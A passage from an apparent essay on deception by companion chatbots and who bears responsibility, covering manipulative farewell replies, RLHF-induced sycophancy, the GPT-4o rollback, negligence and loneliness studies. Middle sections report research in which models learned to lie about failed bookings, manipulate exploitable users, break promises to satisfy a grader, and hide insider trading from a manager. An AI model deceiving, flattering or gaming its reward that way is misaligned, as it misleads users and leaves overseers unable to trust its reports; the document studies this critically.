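Since a kind motive doesn't rule out an intention to deceive, all five companies may intend the same deception. Even a charity that gave the app away, and so passed all four tests, could intend it. But a company that cares only about money might have its chatbot truthfully say "I have your notes from Tuesday" because that sells. The four tests can help decide how much blame a company deserves for a deception, but they can't show whether it intended one.

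Interface designers discussed well-meant deception before companion chatbots became popular. *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (Adar, Tan and Teevan, 2013) defines benevolent deception as deception "aimed at benefitting the user as well as the developer", a definition that allows for mixed motives.

Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* describes some of the hundreds of examples that Adar collected. In the 1960s, when the switching hardware in early electronic phone networks sometimes misdialled, engineers chose to connect the call to the wrong number instead of playing an error message. Most callers assumed that the mistake was theirs, hung up and redialled. More recently, researchers have experimented with rehabilitation robots that under-report how much force patients are exerting, so that they push past what they think they can do. A senior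 centre in Düsseldorf has a fake bus stop outside. Patients with dementia who wander off see the sign and wait there until someone gently invites them back inside.

The phone network is the closest of these to the companion app. Its design spared callers an annoying error message, but it also let the phone company keep a reputation for reliability that it hadn't earned, while customers blamed themselves for the network's faults. It is hard to say which motive dominated. The robot is easier to defend because its makers do well only if the patient recovers, and she could agree in advance to a display that sometimes understates her effort.

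According to Pacific Standard, Adar wanted to distinguish benevolent deception, which benefits the user, from malevolent deception, which benefits the system's owner at the user's expense. This distinction is based on the deception's effects, but the paper's phrase "aimed at" refers to its makers' intent. If a company wrote a greeting to comfort people, but it kept them subscribed while they lost touch with their friends, the greeting could be benevolent in intent and malevolent in effect.

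A product may reveal little about its makers' motives. *AI chatbots need 'deception mode'*, a 2026 column, describes an experiment in which Felicia Fang-Yi Tan and Oded Nov had 240 adults use a chatbot that delayed its answers by two to 20 seconds. The length of the delay was unrelated to what people asked, but they generally preferred the slower answers. A company could add such a delay to please its users, to win their trust and sell them more, or to get by with fewer computers, and the chatbot would behave the same way in each case. The delay may not even benefit users who take it for careful thought, since they may rely on a bad answer because it seemed considered.

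### Whose intention is the company's?

People at the same company may also have different motives. Perhaps the writer of the greeting "I missed you" wanted to comfort people, the product manager wanted renewals, and the investors, who never saw the greeting, wanted revenue to grow. Treating the best or worst of these motives as the company's would be arbitrary.

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that organisations such as corporations, governments and universities can be agents. Pauer-Studer (2014) describes their account as functionalist because it defines an agent as anything with a method for turning its picture of the world and its motivations into action. A company's budgets, targets and approval meetings provide such a method, so it can be an agent without a mysterious collective mind. On this view, we would look for a company's intention in what it measures,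 rewards and approves.

A voting puzzle that List and Pettit studied shows why a company's view can differ from what most of its directors think. Suppose three directors consider whether the greeting earns money by misleading people. It does if many users take it literally and this makes them more likely to renew.

| Director | Do many users take it literally? | Does taking it literally make them renew? | Does it earn money by misleading people? |
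| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority answers contradict each other, even though each director's own answers are consistent. If the board votes only on the last question, the company can truthfully report that most of its directors don't think it profits from deception. If the board votes on the first two questions and the company plans its marketing around the answers, the company acts on the assumption that it does profit from deception. List and Pettit conclude that a group that wants to be consistent must sometimes accept a view that most of its members reject. A company shouldn't be able to escape criticism by choosing which question its board votes on.

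This doesn't excuse the individuals, since the manager is still responsible for setting the renewal target. The but-for test can help identify whose motives mattered. If the company would have released the greeting without the writer's kindness but not without the manager's forecast, the writer deserves credit for her kindness, but it does little to explain why the company acted.

### Choosing not to know

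The investors could say they never knew about the greeting. Whether that is a good excuse depends on why they didn't know. Someone is wilfully blind if she suspects an uncomfortable truth and deliberately avoids confirming it. Wilful blindness is worse than the careless company's ignorance, because nobody at that company suspected anything.

The US Supreme Court defined willful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. A person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The company in that case had copied a fryer without US patent markings that it had bought in Hong Kong, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. A company that makes companion chatbots would be doing something similar if it hired an ethics reviewer but didn't show the reviewer messages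 from users who thought the chatbot loved them.

Wilful blindness isn't quite the same as intending to deceive. A manager who cancels a survey about users' beliefs may want to avoid an awkward meeting, and her plan may not depend on those beliefs. But her ignorance doesn't excuse her, because she chose it. She probably deserves about as much blame as a manager who read the survey and did nothing.

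### Reading intent from conduct

Companies rarely write down that they plan to mislead people, so outsiders have to infer it. A team's performance targets are some evidence of what the company intended. If a team earns bonuses for keeping people in the chat after they say goodbye, the company wants them to stay longer, but the target doesn't show how it plans to keep them there.

Product tests are weaker evidence than they seem. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a design to different users and compares what they do. List Apart's *Dark Patterns* warns that dark patterns (designs that trick users) tend to do very well in such tests. The trick gets more people to do what the company is counting, so staff who see only the numbers may choose a deceptive message in good faith.

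If a company tested an honest version and rejected it, that is stronger evidence of intent to mislead than a deceptive message winning an A/B test. Suppose the company adds "this character has no feelings", sees renewals fall, and removes the sentence. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose half of all companion companies set out to mislead people. If a deceptive message wins the A/B test at 90% of those companies and 70% of the others, learning that it won raises the probability of intent only from 50% to 56%. If 60% of the companies that set out to mislead would remove the honest sentence, but only 10% of the others would, learning that a company removed it raises the probability from 50% to 86%. Even then, staff might have removed it because it spoiled the fiction for people who were never fooled.

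Keeping a feature after learning that it creates a false belief is also evidence of intent, but it shows more directly that the company knows about the belief than that it wants users to hold it. The company may only foresee the belief, and the doctrine of double effect distinguishes foreseeing an effect from intending it. One test is to offer the company a cheap change that would correct the belief and preserve the comfort. If the company refuses, comfort probably wasn't its aim.

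Researchers who audit apps from outside often avoid judging motives. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, cites a definition of dark patterns as designs that benefit the designer at the expense of the user's welfare, "regardless of designer intent". This definition is practical, but an audit that uses it can find widespread dark patterns without showing that anyone planned them.

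### What happens when users say goodbye

A company that wants to comfort people and to keep them subscribed can serve both aims with the same messages for most of the day, but not when a user wants to go to bed. The study of farewells by De Freitas and colleagues is useful because it focuses on that moment.

They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. People did in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with the wellbeing app Flourish. In the longest conversations, the rate passed 50%. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas said that an app that makes money from engagement is "tempted to leverage" a user's goodbye. That temptation is a motive, but it doesn't show that anyone acted on it.

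Their audit of six companion apps found manipulative tactics in an average of 37.4% of replies from five of them. The rates varied widely, from 59% for PolyBuzz and 57% for Talkie to 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, had none, and including it would lower the average to about 31%.

The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a chatbot built for the study for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received one of six replies at random. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending with one of these replies (with the neutral one reworded) and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

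| Reply to the farewell | Average seconds spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Says it has "one more thing" to say | 97.8 | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in a described action | 63.3 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Demands an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43.1 | 0.98 | 47.9 |
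| Begs the user not to leave | 41.7 | 0.93 | 70.0 |

The researchers assigned the replies at random, so this is good evidence that the tactics kept people in the chat. People who received the "one more thing" message were curious, while others wrote back because they were angry. Enjoyment didn't explain the effect. In 75.4% of 250 conversations where people kept writing after a manipulative reply, they said again that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" message worked about as well after five minutes of chat as after 15.

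But the researchers told participants to say goodbye, so some may not have been in a hurry to leave. The "one more thing" message also practically asks for a reply, while "Goodbye and take care" closes the conversation. More importantly for deception, the researchers didn't measure whether anyone believed that the chatbot needed them, so the experiments show that the messages influenced behaviour, but not that they did so through a false belief.

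The rates are even weaker evidence of intent. The researchers take Flourish's clean record as support for their assumption that a wellness product behaves differently from one built for retention. That may be right, but Flourish is a single app, and it differs from the others in more than its purpose. Revenue from engagement can't fully explain the differences either, since the other five apps all benefit from it and their rates range from 13.5% to 59%. On Character.AI, which advertises millions of user-created characters, some of the clinginess may come from the users who wrote them.

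The choice of tactics also looks odd for a company deliberately trying to keep its users. "One more thing" messages held people longest and didn't make them want to quit, but they made up only 15.5% of the manipulative replies. Pleas and expressions of hurt made up 21.1%, although begging was the least effective tactic in the experiment and put many people off. This looks more like a habit picked up in training, or from clingy characters in fiction, than a careful plan. But begging may work much better on someone who has been attached to a chatbot for months.

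Participants in De Freitas's research rated the "one more thing" message as significantly more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they didn't want to quit the app over it. This suggests something slightly different from what he told Karpas (2026) in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, which was that people are not very good at detecting manipulation through fear of missing out. He finds such manipulation especially worrying because it works so well. A company that watched only for complaints and cancellations might never learn that its users had noticed the manipulation.

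In WIRED's *Chatbots Play With Your Emotions to Avoid Saying Goodbye*, Replika said that its companion lets users log off easily and encourages breaks. The company may sincerely have wanted this, even though 31% of Replika's replies in the audit were manipulative. Character.AI said that it hadn't reviewed the study, and Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz didn't respond to requests for comment. None of these companies can easily plead ignorance now, so a repeat of the audit would give better evidence of their intentions than the original did.

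Research from 2026 adds detail about users but little about companies. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* followed 16 people who had begun relationships with AI companions as young adults. One woman's companion would block her during arguments, and winning him back used up her daily free messages, so she had to pay for more. Another woman's companion threatened suicide if she left him, but a different user had created him, basing him on a book character with a mental illness. The paper concludes that AI companions "are designed to hold onto their users". But its evidence comes from interviews with users and extracts from their chats, and six of the 16 had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. One participant thought her companion's unprompted messages might partly be "the platform trying to nudge me into chatting", but also that he might be afraid of being ignored.

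The paper counts constant follow-up questions among the ways companions coax people to stay. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of how GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika respond to vulnerable users, treats follow-up questions as helpful because they can keep a distressed person working through a problem instead of brooding on it. It criticises the platforms for asking fewer of them, and finds no committed engagement strategy in Character.AI's replies to users' inner distress. A line like "Tell me more about how you're feeling" could serve either motive, and we can't tell from the wording which one the company had. It would help to know whether the chatbot stops asking once a user says goodnight, because a company that wanted the questions for the user's sake would have it stop then.

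## Who is answerable for deception that a system learned in training?

A chatbot that keeps asking questions after its user has said goodnight may be doing something nobody planned. Developers shape much of a model's behaviour by rewarding replies that people like, and people sometimes like replies that mislead them. A model can therefore learn a deceptive habit that its developer never asked for and may even have told it to avoid.

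### How approval teaches a model to mislead

In the usual form of this training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices, then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to pick replies that agree with them, the reward model will give such replies higher scores. As *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains, the chatbot then learns to agree with users whether or not they are right, because agreement reliably earns a high score. Researchers call such excessive agreement or flattery "sycophancy".

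A model can learn to give false answers even if no rater wants them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training makes a model more sycophantic when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the high-scoring ones. Suppose a user wrongly thinks her café is profitable, and a model agrees with her in 30 of 100 sample replies, including 12 of the 20 that score highest. Agreement is then twice as common among the highest-scoring replies (60%) as among all the replies (30%), so training the model towards high scores will make it agree more often.

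A model can learn outright deception when its reward comes from users instead of paid raters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small Llama model that had already had safety training. Other language models played its users and gave its replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings and repeated the process several times. In one task, the model had to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to mark the model down for admitting the error, and it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?").

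In another task, the model acted as a therapist to users who wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from background details suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on it. It encouraged them and gave nearly everyone else proper advice. The researchers chose tasks in which they expected trouble and involved no real users, so the results show that this training can teach a model to lie, but not how often this happens in commercial products.

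Telling a model to be honest may not prevent it from learning to deceive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. In a sales task, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing. In a social media task, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The models misbehaved even when El and Zou explicitly instructed them to stay truthful.

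The effect of training also depends on the task. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had eight models converse with a second model that played a naive listener. They measured how much further from the truth the listener's beliefs were at the end of the conversation, and found that this measure matched human judgments of deception better than four others. They report deception in about 26% of turns, although nobody had told the models to deceive. When a Llama model with 70 billion parameters tried to persuade a buyer to view a house, its average score for misleading the buyer, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.20 before instruction training to 0.67 after it. When a smaller Llama model gave nutrition advice, the same kind of training cut the score from 0.44 to 0.13. This may be because a seller can gain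 by misleading a buyer, while a nutritionist has little to gain by misleading a patient.

More capable models may learn to seek high scores from the grader, the automated process that scores their work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

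| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A developer who saw only the late version that broke 9% of its promises might think the model was honest, when it was mostly doing what it expected the grader to reward. Because these versions had no safety training, the figures don't show how often the o3 that OpenAI released would break a promise.

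### Does the system intend to deceive?

If a trained model has intentions of its own, it may seem to be the deceiver, and its developer at most an accessory. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that researchers can apply to software. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed anyway. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were sure to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire even if the car were sure to burn anyway.

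Suppose a companion app aims only to keep its users. It keeps 60% of them when it greets them with "I missed you" and 50% when it uses plain wording. The extra 10 points could come from users' false belief that the app missed them, or from the warm tone alone. To find out whether the app intends the false belief, we imagine that users would hold it whichever greeting they read.

| Greeting | Users kept now | Users kept if the belief is guaranteed, and the belief caused the gain | Users kept if the belief is guaranteed, and the tone caused the gain |
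| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I missed you" | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Plain wording | 50% | 60% | 50% |

If the belief caused the gain, plain wording would work just as well once the belief was guaranteed, so the app intends the belief. If the tone caused the gain, plain wording would still keep only 50% even with the belief guaranteed, so the belief is a side effect.

The gain could also have two causes. If six points come from the belief and four from the pleasure of a warm greeting, guaranteeing the belief alone raises plain wording to 56%, and guaranteeing the pleasure alone raises it to 54%, so neither is enough. Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set that, if guaranteed together, would make the alternative just as good, provided that no smaller part of the set would do. Here the set is the belief and the pleasure, so the app intends both. The belief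 would still count if it contributed four points and the pleasure six, whereas the dominant-motive test would ignore it.

Intending to cause a false belief is not quite the same as deceiving under the full definition Ward uses with other colleagues. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) gives three conditions: the deceiver intentionally causes the other party's decision, the other party has a false belief, and the deceiver doesn't share that belief. The first condition concerns the user's decision to stay rather than her belief. The app intends her to stay whether the belief or the tone caused the gain, so this condition doesn't distinguish the two cases.

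The difference comes from their definition of belief. An agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed that the thing was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it was false. The app sends the same greeting whatever happened while the user was away, so it doesn't believe that it missed her. If she stays because she thinks it did, and would leave if she learned otherwise, she has a false belief and the app has deceived her. If she stays for the tone, and would stay even if she learned that it hadn't missed her, she doesn't count as believing that it did, at least as far as staying is concerned, so the app hasn't deceived her.

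This matches the simpler test's result, but oddly, a woman who sincerely tells her sister that the app misses her might not count as believing it. If she also cancelled a holiday so that the app wouldn't be lonely, she would then have a false belief that affects what she does. The definition still wouldn't call this deception, because the app didn't intend her to cancel. Someone who cares about effects on users would want to count it.

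The test can also give different results for the trained chatbot and the process that trained it. Ward and colleagues discuss a program that learned to play a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of the program, it still carried on to the end, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. A chatbot might similarly go on saying "I missed you" even if users were certain to believe this without being told. Users' false belief would then explain why training favoured the phrase, which makes this functional deception, but the chatbot wouldn't intend the belief.

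Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4. When a user thought he was having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for help. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests it had intended him to get help. The result was stranger when a user asked it to translate French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until he named the explosive, or that naming it made the model give more weight to avoiding harm.

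Some philosophers would say that a test of this kind only describes behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* accepts that treating a model as if it had beliefs and aims often helps to predict what it will do, but contrasts this with the view that a real belief requires an internal structure that represents it. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't settle the question. The models that Williams and colleagues trained nearly always justified their harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, even though they had learned to give it because it earned good ratings.

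Shkolnikov thinks that researchers often infer too much from behaviour. He imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it will trade and hide the trade, but not because hiding it misleads anyone. He makes a similar complaint about *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, which asked 16 models whether one person could reach another through a chain of contacts. Its "deceptive intention" score rises if a model does better when the chain is complete than when it is broken. As Shkolnikov points out, a model could make more mistakes on one kind of question simply because that kind is harder for it.

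His own experiment comes closer to testing for an aim. Two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, played a trading system that had used a secret tip and had to report to a manager called Amy. The preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when Amy didn't already know about it than when she did. These are averages, and negatively worded questions produced gaps of only eight points and one point. Still, the models' preferences depended partly on whether there was anyone to mislead, which isn't true of the coins.

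Shkolnikov nevertheless denies that the aim belongs to the model, for the same reason he compares a model to a person reading out a script. Telling the models to hide the source raised Gemma's preference for concealment by about 48 points and Qwen's by about 24, compared with giving them only a motive to hide it.

Intention doesn't seem to require that the aim originate in the model. People also get their aims from somewhere, and a fraudster who learned the trade from his father still intends to cheat his customers. Shkolnikov would reply that living things, even bacteria, have internal states that their surroundings don't fully determine. That may affect whether a model deserves blame, but it isn't obvious why it should affect whether the model is trying to mislead Amy. The evidence seems to support saying that some models sometimes act in order to mislead, in the limited sense that their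 behaviour depends on whether it will mislead someone. It doesn't show that they have minds like ours, or that the aim began with them.

Even if the system had intended to deceive, its developer would still bear some responsibility. Similarly, a dog's intent to bite doesn't excuse the person who trained it as a guard dog and left the gate open.

### What OpenAI decided about GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes its replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Nobody reported how many of them formed false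 beliefs, but a person who took the praise for an honest opinion would have been misled about her work or her plans.

OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, so by its own account the company released the opposite of what it intended. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some users blamed sycophancy on a side effect of training, while many thought it was a deliberate way to keep people engaged. But even if OpenAI's account is true, the company made at least three decisions that it can't attribute to the model.

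OpenAI chose what to reward. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Using such ratings isn't obviously wrong, since a thumbs down often reveals a real mistake. But Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky. *Position* (2026), which argues for models that serve users' wellbeing, later called sycophancy "a predictable failure mode" of rewarding approval.

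Developers can choose other training rewards. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty for moving the listener's beliefs away from the truth. In the house-selling task, it scored 0.11 for misleading the buyer, while the standard instruction-trained version scored 0.49. Its score for doing the task well was also lower, at 0.40 instead of 0.53. The researchers don't consider this drop significant, but it could matter to an estate agent. A company that rejects such a penalty because it would reduce sales is choosing to accept more lies, even if it doesn't choose each one.

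OpenAI also chose which tests to require before release, and none of them tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time and had research under way on emotional reliance. A standard test might not have been enough. Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy and toxicity on their manipulative models, and often found little or no change from before training. They found no difference when only 2% of users were exploitable. Adding safety data to the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. Using another model to filter out bad conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the manipulative model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

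These results help the case of a developer who ran the usual tests in good faith and found nothing. But they also show what a better test would involve, such as checking how the model treats the users who are easiest to exploit. Williams and colleagues point out that only the developer can check the model's replies on the kinds of conversation used in training.

Finally, OpenAI released the update even though some of its expert testers had warned that the model felt slightly off. They hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem. A small group of users had tried the update and liked it, and OpenAI gave their reaction more weight, which it later called "the wrong call". The users' reaction was weak evidence, and the testers' unease was more informative, because OpenAI had just trained the model to win users' approval and a flattering model would probably do well in such a trial.

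### Negligence

OpenAI's mistake falls between deliberate deception and a blameless accident. Negligence is a useful standard for such cases because it depends on what a developer should have foreseen and prevented, rather than on what it wanted or what happened as a result. The American judge Learned Hand gave a rough formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it guards against multiplied by the probability of that harm.

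Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new reward will teach a companion chatbot to mislead isolated users, and that this would do $5 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000. A trial with simulated isolated users costs $100,000 and would catch the problem half the time. It would prevent $250,000 of expected harm, more than it costs, so skipping it is negligent. A standard sycophancy test might cost only $5,000, but if it can't detect a habit that appears only with isolated users, it prevents none of this harm and can't replace the trial.

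Someone who thinks blame depends on intention may object that a negligent developer meant no harm. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argues that we can blame people for acting in ignorance only if we can trace the ignorance to an earlier choice that they knew was wrong. On that view, a manager who cancels a trial despite knowing that users could get hurt is to blame, but one who never thought of running a trial may not be. This seems too lenient towards a company that sells friendship, since working out how lonely people might react is part of its job. Strawson's account of resentment can explain why, because never thinking about people can also show disregard for them.

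Negligence law doesn't cover users harmed by deceptive behavior that no reasonable test would have found, but a company can still owe them compensation without being at fault.

The standard also changes as people learn more. In early 2022, a developer might reasonably have failed to expect that rewarding approval would produce flattery. A developer who makes the same mistake after the GPT-4o episode has much less excuse. OpenAI's conduct seems closer to negligence than to recklessness, because its testers hadn't told it what was wrong. But OpenAI had discussed sycophancy before, which makes the case borderline. Its quick withdrawal of the update counts in its favour.

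### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We hold manufacturers responsible for their machines because they can predict and control what the machines do. If a machine keeps learning and its maker can't predict its behaviour even in principle, blaming the maker seems unfair. We can't sensibly blame the machine either, so nobody is responsible. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

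Developers can probably foresee the kind of deception a model might learn, even if they can't foresee each instance. Nobody at a company could have predicted that its chatbot would discourage a particular user from flying to New York by mentioning the weather. But the company only needed to predict that a model that loses points for admitting errors might learn to hide them, which is much easier. Similarly, a driving instructor who praises students only for arriving early can expect some of them to speed, even if he can't know which ones will or on which roads.

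Matthias could answer that developers cannot predict even the general kind of habit some systems will learn. Even then, the developer decides whether to release the system. A company that does not know how its system will affect lonely people has a reason to try it on a few of them under supervision first, and its ignorance does not excuse releasing it to 10,000.

Another philosopher, Daniel Tigard, argued in 2021 that there is no such gap, because holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. We can ask a company to explain what went wrong, withdraw a product, repair the damage or accept blame, and it may owe some of these even if it doesn't owe them all. OpenAI explained its error and withdrew the update without anyone first settling how much blame it deserved.

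Blaming the system adds little to this. The late version of o3 often wrote in its reasoning that it was choosing between its promise and the task, which looks more like knowing wrongdoing than anything the app in the retention example does. But developers can retrain such a model without resenting it, and it has nothing to compensate anyone with. Kneer's worry about blaming robots also applies, since blaming the model could let the company that chose the reward avoid responsibility.

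There may be a few cases in which nobody is to blame for deception that a system learned in training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how a model can become sycophantic after training on pairs of better and worse replies that seem to have nothing to do with sycophancy. It picks up the habit from the "teacher" models used to make the data. Suppose that a small company built a companion app in 2024 with a public dataset of this kind. The people who compiled the dataset weren't thinking about companion apps, and the company had no obvious reason to suspect the data. If it also tested the app carefully with isolated users and found no problem, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the flattery that those users later received. But the company made money from the subscriptions that the flattery brought in, and only the company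 can retrain the chatbot. It should do so, tell its users what happened, and offer refunds to those who stayed because they took the flattery seriously.

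## How should a deception be judged when it helps some users and harms others?

Some users who could claim those refunds may not want them. Suppose the app's flattery led one user to enter her paintings in a competition, which she enjoyed, and led another to quit his job and live off his savings. To judge the flattery, we need to know how much systems that seem to care about people help and harm them, and how to weigh one user's benefit against another's loss.

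### Paro in dementia care

*Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a systematic review of assistive devices, counts seven studies in which Paro, a robot seal, significantly improved mood, loneliness or quality of life, and two in which people needed less psychiatric medication. But many of the trials were very small. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* lists one in which nine Australians in long-term care spent three afternoons a week with Paro for five weeks while nine others had reading sessions. Paro increased quality of life and pleasure in the first group. In a New Zealand trial with 17 people in each group, Paro slightly reduced depression and loneliness compared with crafts, films or bingo, but had no main effect on quality of life.

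*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* covers 85 people with dementia in six homes. The researchers randomly assigned each home to one or three sessions a week with the robot Paro for a month. With three sessions, caregivers' burden scores fell by 3.29 points (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 6.26). Residents' symptoms improved by 1.98 points, which could be due to chance. Every home used the robot, so the trial compares more sessions with fewer. The clearer benefit went to the caregivers, who presumably knew that Paro was a machine.

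*Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a ten-week programme in which people with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation benefited more from the robotic seal Paro. If people with severe dementia are the most likely to believe the seal is alive, that false belief may not be the main source of the benefit.

None of these trials tested whether residents feel better because they think Paro cares about them. The review *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics* describes the closest test, an 18-month study of 30 residents that compared Paro with a stuffed lion in occasional 15-minute sessions. The Paro group showed more positive expressions and reported less loneliness, and people talked more to Paro than to the lion. This separates the effect of Paro's movements and sounds from the comfort of a soft toy. But residents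 may have talked more to Paro because they thought it was listening, or just because a seal that turns its head is more interesting than a lion that doesn't move.

### Chatbots and loneliness

Researchers could test whether a false belief does people good by giving two groups the same conversation and misleading only one. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) came close to this design. Participants spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a similar chatbot they had been led to think was human, talking to a person, watching YouTube or doing nothing.

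| Activity | People analysed | Average loneliness before | Average loneliness after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talked to a chatbot, knowing what it was | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talked to a chatbot, believing it was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talked to a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watched YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Did nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a person did, even among people who knew it was a chatbot. The standardised effect, which adjusts for how much people's scores vary, was 0.25 for those who knew and 0.30 for those who thought it was human. Both are small by the usual convention.

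The comparison is weak, though encouraging for anyone who wants to build an honest companion. Only 37% of the people who met the disguised chatbot believed it was human, and the researchers excluded the rest from the analysis, which undid the benefit of random assignment. The believers were also lonelier at the start, so they had more room to improve. And the experiment tested the belief that a chatbot is human, while the usual false belief about companion apps is that the software cares.

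In another of their experiments, the relief came mainly from feeling heard. It is unclear whether this involves a false belief. A chatbot does process and respond to what a user types, but the researchers' definition of feeling heard includes a sense that the listener has empathy and respect.

The relief may also be brief. In a week-long experiment by the same team, a daily chat kept reducing loneliness. But De Freitas (2026) notes in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that the benefits did not accumulate from one session to the next. He also cites an experiment in which texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, although the participants had briefly met that person face to face.

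In a larger, four-week trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. On average, people became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year might explain both changes.

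People who chatted for longer each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. These associations were small. The largest, with emotional dependence, had a coefficient of 0.10 on a scale from 1 to 5. People chose how long to chat, so a failing marriage, for example, might have made someone both chat more and become lonelier.

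The randomised comparisons are better evidence about design, and they don't suggest that the most humanlike version does the most harm. At the same amount of use, people who talked to the engaging voice were less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but less dependent.

Fang and colleagues also asked people at the end of the study how they saw the chatbot. Those who thought it shared their emotions tended to be more dependent on it, while those who thought it recognised their distress and expressed concern tended to socialise more. Only the first group clearly held a false belief. But these beliefs were not randomly assigned, so dependence could have led to the belief instead of the other way round.

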